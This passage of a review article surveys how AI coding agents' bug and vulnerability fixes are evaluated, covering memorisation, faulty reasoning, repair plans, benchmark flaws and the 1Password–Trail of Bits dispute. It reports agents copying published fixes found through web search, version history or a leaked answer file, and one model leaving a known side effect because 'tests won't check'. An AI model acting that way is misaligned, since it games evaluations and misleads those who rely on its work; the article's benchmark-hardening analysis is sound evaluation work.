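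Comparing text can miss some memorised patches, however. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compared two versions of Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had been trained on the code being tested. The version trained on the code could reproduce its logic in different words. A patch that looks nothing like the developers' fix may therefore still come from memory. Comparing text can also mistake an independently written patch for a memorised one, which is a risk with the agents' patches that resembled historical fixes in the PatchBench study.

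The most convincing check uses bugs that appeared after the model's release. *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 41 such Java bugs for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried two repair agents on them.

| Repair agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correct repairs, Defects4J | Correct repairs, newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 66 of 835 (8%) | 5 of 41 (12%) |
| ReinFix | 192 of 835 (23%) | 13 of 41 (32%) |

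Neither agent did worse on the bugs whose fixes the model could not have seen, which shows that the agents can repair some bugs without having memorised the fix. Memory may still have helped on Defects4J. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that an older and a newer benchmark also contain different tasks, and the newer bugs may be easier.

### False beliefs behind correct patches

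Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check their claims about a program against the facts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, did this for 400 runs, in which four open models each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. They used open models because companies usually hide the full reasoning of commercial ones. The tasks include adding features as well as fixing bugs.

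GPT-5.6 Luna picked out every claim in the reasoning that somebody could check against the task description, the original code or library documentation. It found 76,537 such claims, or 191 per run. An agent using the same model then looked for evidence for and against each claim, without seeing the patch or the test results. It judged 11.2% of the claims false. The researchers checked a sample of these "false" verdicts by hand and confirmed 86.3%, which implies that at least 9.6% of all claims were false. The true share may be higher, because the researchers didn't look for false claims the agent had missed.

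The models were more accurate about the requirements than about the code. Only 5.5% of claims about the requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7% of claims about what a proposed fix would achieve. Most of the false claims were about functions and files that existed but did not behave as the model described.

False claims also occurred in 96.7% of the successful runs. Some did no harm because the agent found its mistake in time. In one run, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected itself when its own check failed. In other runs, the patch didn't depend on the false claim. An agent can therefore write a correct patch even when it misunderstands a good deal about the surrounding code.

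Counting false claims is also a poor way to predict failure, since a false claim matters only if the patch relies on it. For each model, the share of claims that were false was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs than in successful ones.

### Correcting a false claim

The researchers worked backwards from the 188 failed patches. For each one, they worked out what was wrong with the code, then searched the model's reasoning for a false claim that could explain the error. They found at least one such claim for 127 of the patches.

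In one example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to change the forum software NodeBB so that ordinary users could not create certain reserved tags. The model considered whether the check should be case-sensitive and wrote, "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so with the model's patch an ordinary user could type "LOCKED" and still create the reserved tag "locked".

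The researchers then replayed each failed run to just before the agent submitted its patch, sent the agent a message correcting one false claim, and let it revise its work. In 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), the agent fixed the defect linked to that claim, usually with a small edit.

This resembles Zeller's test of a cause. But the researchers already knew the defect when they chose which claim to correct, so their message was also a strong hint. They didn't compare it with a neutral message, such as a request to check the patch again. The 89.0% figure therefore partly measures how well agents act on a hint.

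Only 21 of the 182 corrections (11.5%) led to a patch that passed all the tests. Many patches had other defects, and sometimes the tests didn't cover the behaviour that the agent had fixed, as with the tag in NodeBB. Some failures may also have come from the broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

### What written reasoning leaves out

For the other 61 failed patches, the researchers found no false claim that explained the defect. Some of these defects arose only when the agent edited the code. In one run, Qwen3.6 wrote a new file by hand in patch format, which gives the number of lines in a header. The header gave 77 lines but the file had 81, so the submitted patch left out the end of the file. In another run, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed a function it had to move to a new file, but it deleted the function from the old file and never added it to the new one.

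These cases show that reasoning can be right when the patch is wrong. The reverse, a correct patch without sound reasoning behind it, is harder to detect. Written reasoning influences the patch because it becomes part of the model's input. But the model also does a great deal of computation that never appears as text, and the written reasoning may not describe it. A model could choose a patch because it resembles many others in its training data and still write a convincing explanation of the bug.

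Written reasoning can nevertheless reveal problems that tests miss. In one successful run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a function to the lists that web pages use, but its code also made the function's name appear whenever a program looped through a list in a certain way. The model left this side effect in because "tests won't check", and the patch passed.

### Does a better diagnosis lead to a better repair?

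If models really use a diagnosis, giving them a better one should produce better patches. BRIEF comes close to testing this. It gathers a method's documentation, the failing tests and the surrounding code, then has a model turn them into a repair plan. The plan states

- what the code is supposed to do;
- how it fails to do that;
- what each failing test expects;
- which rules a repair has to respect;
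- where the code has to change, and whether to add, remove or modify something.

The same model, in a separate call, checks the plan against the evidence and can send it back for revision. If the plan hasn't passed after three rounds, BRIEF discards it and the repair agent works without one.

Su and colleagues added BRIEF to two repair agents and ran them on 835 Defects4J bugs. They counted a patch as correct only if it matched the developers' fix or passed a manual review.

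| Repair agent and model | Correct repairs without BRIEF | Correct repairs with BRIEF |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66 | 204 |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6 Luna | 59 | 256 |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 192 | 309 |
| ReinFix, GPT-6 Luna | 203 | 327 |

In the first of these combinations, correct repairs of single-hunk bugs (those that need changes in only one block of code) rose from 60 to 169. RepairAgent had much more room to improve than ReinFix because it solved few bugs on its own.

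Some of the gain comes from having more information. To separate this from the effect of the plan, the researchers gave RepairAgent with GPT-6 Luna only parts of BRIEF:

| What the repair agent received | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 59 |
| The collected documentation, tests and code | 127 |
| A plan based on the same material | 216 |
| A plan that had also gone through checking | 256 |

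The agent made 68 more repairs when given the extra material, and another 89 when a model first turned that material into a plan. Since the material was the same in both cases, the second gain is good evidence that working out the problem before editing helps.

It is less clear that a correct diagnosis is what helps. A BRIEF plan describes the required change as well as the problem, so it already contains part of the solution. BRIEF also starts with the location to repair, so much of the debugging is already done. Nobody independently checked whether the plans identified the cause correctly. GPT-6 Luna accepted plans for 97.4% of the bugs, but only 31.5% of those plans led to a correct repair. DeepSeek-V3.2 was stricter, accepting plans for 29.5% of the bugs, and 64.6% of those led to a correct repair.

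The plan might also have helped the models recall old fixes, since Defects4J is public. On the 41 newer bugs, BRIEF raised the number of correct repairs from 5 to 8 with RepairAgent and from 13 to 16 with ReinFix. Those gains are some evidence against recall, but they are too small to rule it out. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent true, false and irrelevant diagnoses, without suggesting any code change, and compare the patches.

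### Telling a model to find the root cause

Requiring a diagnosis in the prompt takes much less effort. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an instruction that closely follows Zeller's method. The agent must reproduce the failure, trace it back to the line where the program's state first becomes wrong, predict which inputs should fail, and test that prediction before editing the code. The instruction also forbids common symptom patches, such as ignoring an exception or handling only the example in the bug report.

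The researchers didn't report how well the root-cause instruction worked. It was one of eight instructions that they gave to separate runs of the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Others asked the agent, for example, to write tests first or to explore the project before editing. Together, the eight runs solved 305 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (61%), counting an issue as solved if at least one run solved it. Judging by the paper's figures, eight ordinary attempts by the same model would solve about 48% on the same measure. Varying the instructions may therefore help, though the two sets of runs had different budgets.

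The paper also tested a prompt that made the agent review its finished patch up to three times. One of the prompt's five steps was to check whether each edit removed the cause or only hid a symptom. The agent solved 184 issues with this prompt, compared with 189 in a single attempt without it, and took more than four times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. This result, too, applies to the whole prompt, not to the root-cause step alone. The most direct evidence for such an instruction is still Arimbur's experiment on short programs, where asking for the root cause first nearly doubled one model's gain from repair.

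Mohsin and colleagues had more success with a check that didn't rely on the agent's self-assessment. Their system ran the agent's test on the patched code and on the unpatched code. If the test passed both times, it had never triggered the bug, so the system gave the patch no credit and searched elsewhere in the project. The full search solved 264 of the 500 issues, compared with 237 when the researchers removed the run on unpatched code. A patch that fixes only the symptom can still pass this check.

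## Why do studies of AI bug fixing disagree?

Published success rates for AI bug fixing run from about 25% to well over 90%, and differences between models explain only part of that range. The score also depends on what counts as a fix, what information the agent starts with, and which bugs the researchers chose. In one dispute, two companies calculated success rates of 26% and 86% from the same patches.

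### Four checks on each patch

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured several of these effects at Northwestern University. They collected 112 past bugs with security implications from 84 open-source projects. Of these, 25 were in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. An agent received the project and a description of the bug, and its patch then had to pass four checks:

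1. The patched project compiles.
2. The proof-of-concept input (PoC) no longer triggers the crash in any of ten runs. The repetition matters for bugs that depend on timing, which show up only sometimes.
3. The project's older tests, known as regression tests, still pass.
4. The developer's test passes. This is the test that the maintainers added together with their own fix.

A PoC covers one bad input. A developer's test usually covers the behaviour the maintainers wanted on nearby inputs as well.

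Le and colleagues ran three Claude models in the same open-source agent, OpenCode:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the older tests | Passes the developer's test | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

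A benchmark that used only the proof of concept (PoC) would make the task look nearly solved, but a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that passed the PoC check failed the maintainers' test. The projects' older tests barely separated good patches from bad ones, which is unsurprising because the projects already had those tests when they had the bug. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on the older tests than Sonnet 4.0, even though far more of its patches passed the maintainers' test.

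Le and colleagues found that from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose by 12.5 percentage points, and the share that passed the developer's test rose by 16.9. The gap between the two is still large, but it has narrowed a little. Over the whole period, then, their figures don't support their conclusion that models are improving faster at stopping crashes than at satisfying maintainers.

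### Two fixes for PHP's range()

A bug in the programming language PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two end points, shows what the developer's test adds. The faulty code checked whether both end points were text by adding two numbers that stood for their types. Some pairs of different types gave a total as high as two pieces of text would. PHP then tried to read a value that wasn't text as text, and a call such as `range(9.9, [])` crashed it.

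Le and colleagues compare two possible patches. The maintainers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check of the two types. A more defensive patch keeps the sum but adds a check, just before PHP reads the text, that raises an error if either end point is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests.

But PHP deliberately allows some mixed pairs. `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the text `'0'` to a number and count down from 9.9. The maintainers' patch does this, while the defensive patch rejects the call with an error. The developer's test makes this call and compares the result with the expected list, so only the maintainers' patch passes.

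### When a correct patch fails

As on SWE-bench, a correct patch can fail a maintainer's test for reasons unrelated to the bug. Le and colleagues found an example in Fiber, a web framework written in Go. The agent removed the cause of the bug, then expanded an existing test in `ctx_test.go` to cover the new behaviour. The maintainers had changed the same test. The harness couldn't insert their version because the original lines were no longer there, so it recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test on the patch.

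Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before they add the maintainers' tests. This prevents collisions, but it doesn't fix tests that require an incidental detail, such as the function name in the pylint example. *CVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of recent flaws in Python projects, corrected five tests that rejected valid fixes, which raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points.

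Le and colleagues treat the developer's-test score as a lower bound on patch quality, though they acknowledge that maintainers' tests can be incomplete. That lower bound is safe only if bad patches never pass, and an incomplete test can let them through. The score can therefore be too high or too low, and the 33 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash but failed the developer's test are not necessarily bad repairs.

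*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) describes an easy way to find correct patches that were recorded as failures. Models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix word for word, and these copies must pass. On a set of Defects4J bugs for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the archived results listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. A test harness that wrongly fails one model's patches more often than another's can distort a ranking. Most other recorded failures were real, though. Nafis reran a random sample of 160, and 147 of the 152 that gave a conclusive result failed again.

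More tests can't settle every comparison either, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right. Nafis illustrates this with two tools, A and B, that each submit one patch for each of four bugs:

- On one bug, A's patch is correct and B's is wrong.
- On another, both submit the same patch, so it can't separate them.
- On a third, B's patch is wrong, and A's passes all the tests but nobody has reviewed it.
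- On the last, A's patch is wrong, and B's passes all the tests but nobody has reviewed it.

Let *a* be 1 if A's unreviewed patch is correct and 0 if it isn't, and define *b* the same way for B. A's lead is then

(1 + *a* − *b*) / 4,

which is anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points. A new test that refutes B's unreviewed patch puts A ahead for certain. But without the bug that A clearly won, the lead would be (*a* − *b*) / 3. Refuting both unreviewed patches would then only produce a tie, so somebody would have to confirm that one of them was correct.

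People can't always tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Generated tests that compared each patch with the developers' version flagged 260 as suspicious, and 215 of those had passed the projects' tests. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

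### What the agent knows at the start

Le and colleagues also kept the model and the bugs the same and changed only the information in the prompt. These results are for Sonnet 4.0:

| Information added | Bugs | Stops the crash | Passes the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test commands | 25 in C or C++ | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| Build and test commands | 62 in Go | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
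| Build and test commands | 25 in Rust | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| Readable PoC | 62 in Go | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| Binary PoC | 25 in C or C++ | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Go and Rust projects mostly share standard build commands, which an agent can guess. C and C++ projects each have their own build procedure, and an agent that can't build the program can't test its patch. The 20-point gain amounts to five bugs in a single run, so its exact size is uncertain.

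The PoCs for Go were short programs that called the faulty function, so the agent could see how the failure occurred and check its patch against the input later used to score it. With the PoC, the agent stopped the crash for 16 more bugs but passed the developer's test, which is a harder check, for only four more.

The binary PoCs made no difference, but this doesn't prove they are useless. The agent stopped 23 of the 25 crashes without them, and the bug descriptions already included a crash report that pointed to the faulty area.

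### Finding the answer instead of the bug

An agent can also find the published fix. In separate runs, Le and colleagues gave Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5, access that a careless benchmark might leave open:

- With web search on, the agent opened the maintainers' fix for a bug in the Go package xz within its first four web requests. It later cited the page in its summary.
- With the project's version history available, it searched for an earlier fix mentioned in the bug report on a web-page sanitizer called bluemonday, and copied the change almost line for line.
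- In an early version of the harness, it read a configuration file that gave the location of the correct patch for a PHP bug. Its edits matched that patch exactly.

Searching the history was reasonable, and a human developer would have done the same. But the patches for xz and bluemonday passed the PoC and the developer's test, so even a good oracle can't show whether a fix was copied. The harness has to prevent the agent from finding the fix. By default, Le and colleagues delete the history, block internet access and store the answers where the agent can't read them.

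*CVE-Bench* goes further and gives agents only a limited set of tools for reading, editing and testing code, with no shell. This prevents most cheating, but agents normally use a shell to investigate failures, so the score is a less reliable measure of how they would perform at work.

Other faults in the harness make agents look worse than they are. Claude Code sends each shell command to a second model for a safety check. The Northwestern harness had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes before it ran. At that rate, 15 commands would use up the half hour the study normally allowed for each bug. The agent's record didn't show the delay, so anyone reading the results would have blamed the model.

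Le and colleagues checked 13 benchmarks and datasets for nine problems. Researchers use five of them with AI agents, and each of those five had at least one of the problems. SEC-bench, for example, comes with each project's full history. Unless Shen and colleagues removed that history, it may partly explain why agents' patches on SEC-bench were closer to the developers' own when the agents could explore the project.

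### 26% or 86%?

All of these issues came up in a dispute over *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password manager company 1Password. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser. They chose flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that all six were less than two months old so that the models wouldn't remember the fixes.

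The agents worked in three modes with nine different prompts, and each model made 20 attempts at every combination for every flaw. This produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. 1Password reports these results for the other 6,080:

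| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and made no erroneous changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw safely but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Trail of Bits (2026), in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, objects that the 26% figure combines fair attempts with ones in which the agent was put at a disadvantage. Two of the nine prompts, which account for 22% of the data, told the agent to apply the wrong fix. One of the three modes, which accounts for 36% of the data, didn't let the agent build or run the program. Both models used their default reasoning settings, not the highest. The result also depends heavily on the choice of flaws, since the success rate ranged from 3% for one flaw to 60% for another.

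Trail of Bits then recalculated the results using only the trials in which the agent could run code and had not been given the wrong fix. In these, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that 1Password supplied. Trail of Bits states that blocking this exploit does not prove the repair is complete. The PoC scores in the Northwestern study are similar and have the same weakness.

The recount changed both the sample and the definition of success, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated exactly from the two figures, but they can be bounded. Successful patches made up 26.0% of 6,080, or about 1,580. Even if all of them came from the 3,067 fairer trials, the success rate there would be about 52%. By 1Password's own grades, at least 34 of the 60 points between 26% and 86% therefore come from counting a blocked exploit as a fix. Removing only the wrong-fix prompts could raise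 the 26% to at most 33%.

This calculation assumes that 1Password's grades are accurate, which is questionable because the two models graded their own patches and each other's. According to Trail of Bits, a model's grade for its own patch matched a human reviewer's in 65.9% of cases when there were five possible outcomes, and in 87.7% when the only question was whether the patch had fixed the original flaw.

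Some grading errors can make the success rate look too low, and others can make it look too high. For a flaw in the web-messaging software ActiveMQ, 8% of verdicts penalised a change that a correct fix was supposed to make. For the Linux flaw, the official fix used as the reference answer contained a bug. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, notes that 248 of 783 patches repeated the bug and that the graders caught it in only 24 of them. Correcting those grades could only lower the success rate for that flaw.

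The conflict over instructions is harder to resolve. Trail of Bits points out that agents given an example exploit were instructed to stop once their patch blocked it, and the graders then marked them down for leaving other routes of attack open. This is an unfair test of what the models can do, but anyone who deploys such a patch still needs those routes closed.

The wrong-fix prompts are also somewhat useful if their results are reported separately. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* gives fix rates of 15.2% with wrong guidance and 50.4% with none, and flyingpenguin gives 65.0% with correct guidance. These rates include patches with side effects, so they are higher than the rates for complete success. 1Password's post reports complete success rates of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, though the second figure may be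 the 15.2% that also counts patches with side effects. Either way, an agent given a confident but mistaken diagnosis tends to follow it.

### People make mistakes too

1Password didn't test human developers on the same flaws, so there is no human figure to compare with its 26%. Trail of Bits offers some evidence from its security reviews, where it checked the first fixes that developers submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities in their own software. Of those fixes, 283 (12.5%) didn't fully resolve the problem, even though the developers had detailed reports and knew somebody would check their work. But these were ordinary findings from client projects, and Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would need the same tasks and conditions.

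In one case, a person and an agent did work on the same bug, in the web server freenginx. Perl code could destroy a callback (a piece of code saved for later) before the server used it. An agent working with a Trail of Bits engineer wrote one fix, and the maintainer wrote another. Both fixes kept the callback alive for longer, which introduced the same new crash. If a request timed out, the server made the request unusable before releasing the callback, and releasing it could run code that still tried to use the request. The agent's patch also left open one route to the original bug that the maintainer's patch closed.

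Trail of Bits also reports what happened to patches from Patch the Planet, a project it runs with OpenAI in which agents write fixes and engineers direct and check them. By mid-September, maintainers had decided on 186 patches. They merged 126, including 91 (49% of the 186) in which they accepted the security fix as first proposed. They explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds, and most of the others they closed had been superseded by other work. Because expert engineers worked with the agents, these figures can't show what an agent would achieve alone.

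1Password and Trail of Bits both have an interest in the outcome. 1Password was launching a research lab, and its paper criticised a patch from the project that Trail of Bits runs. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that all three 1Password authors had come from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked.

In an update on 26 October, 1Password limited its claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities" and conceded that its constraints may have held the agents back. A Japanese news report from December, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), gives the paper's title with the same restriction. Neither 26% nor 86% is a good estimate of how often an agent will correctly fix an ordinary bug.

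### Which bugs, and what counts as fixed

The studies with stricter checks agree better once their choice of bugs is visible:

| Study | Bugs | What counts as a fix | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Six new flaws with complex fixes | All known routes closed and no erroneous changes, as graded by two models | 26.0%, average of two models |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 flaws whose fix lies away from the crash | No related crashes and correct behaviour on other inputs | 59.2%, best agent |
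| Le and colleagues | 112 bugs whose fix came with a test | Passes the developer's test | 60.7%, best model |
| Team Atlanta | 63 varied flaws from a competition | Passes the tests and an expert's reading | About 71%, best combination |
| Trail of Bits | 1Password's six flaws, fairer trials only | Blocks the supplied exploit | 86%, both models together |

Each way of choosing bugs introduces a different bias. Le and colleagues needed projects that build quickly and fixes that came with tests, which favours well-maintained software. Shen and colleagues deliberately left out the easier crashes. CVE-Bench tends to include flaws with compact fixes.

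*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, notes that news summaries often left out the word "complex" when they reported the 26%, and it calls the 86% far too generous. Wheeler advises against assuming that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, and expects it to do best on fixes confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines, and worst on fixes that depend on local knowledge or spread across the program. The results in the table fit this, although no study there varied complexity while keeping everything else the same.

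### How to test a tool

For a published score, Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests asking the vendor whether the score required more than stopping a crash, whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, what the prompt said about building and testing, and how the vendor counted timeouts. A team can learn more by trying the tool on bugs it has already fixed:

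1. **Score each job separately.** Record whether the tool noticed the bug, found the faulty code, explained the failure and repaired it. If the prompt includes a failing test, the tool gets no credit for detection.
2. **Include correct code.** Add the fixed versions of faulty functions and some files with no known bugs, then count false alarms and harmful edits. If faulty code is rarer in the team's projects than in the test, recalculate precision for the real share.
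3. **Use bugs newer than the model.** The fix should date from after the model's training data ends, or come from private code. Remove later history and block web access, or the agent may find the fix anyway.
4. **Hide the tests that decide the score.** They should include valid inputs that must keep working as well as inputs that trigger the bug. Run the team's own fix through the harness first, because if it fails, the harness is at fault. Count timeouts and colliding test files separately from bad patches.
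5. **Repeat the runs.** Report the average, not the best run. Repetition can't make up for having too few bugs. With one run on each of *n* bugs and a success rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). A score of 60% on 112 bugs is therefore uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, and the same score on 25 bugs by about 19.
6. **Measure human time per confirmed fix.** Divide all the hours that people spend reading reports, reviewing patches and correcting them by the number of fixes they finally accept. Include the time spent on patches they reject.

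The price of running the model can understate the full cost of a fix. 1Password paid $2.11 to $2.81 for each attempt, so at a 26% success rate a complete fix cost about $8 to $11. That excludes the time spent reviewing roughly four patches to find the good one. If each patch takes an hour to review, the team spends about four hours per fix, and the tool saves time only if writing the fix by hand would have taken longer.
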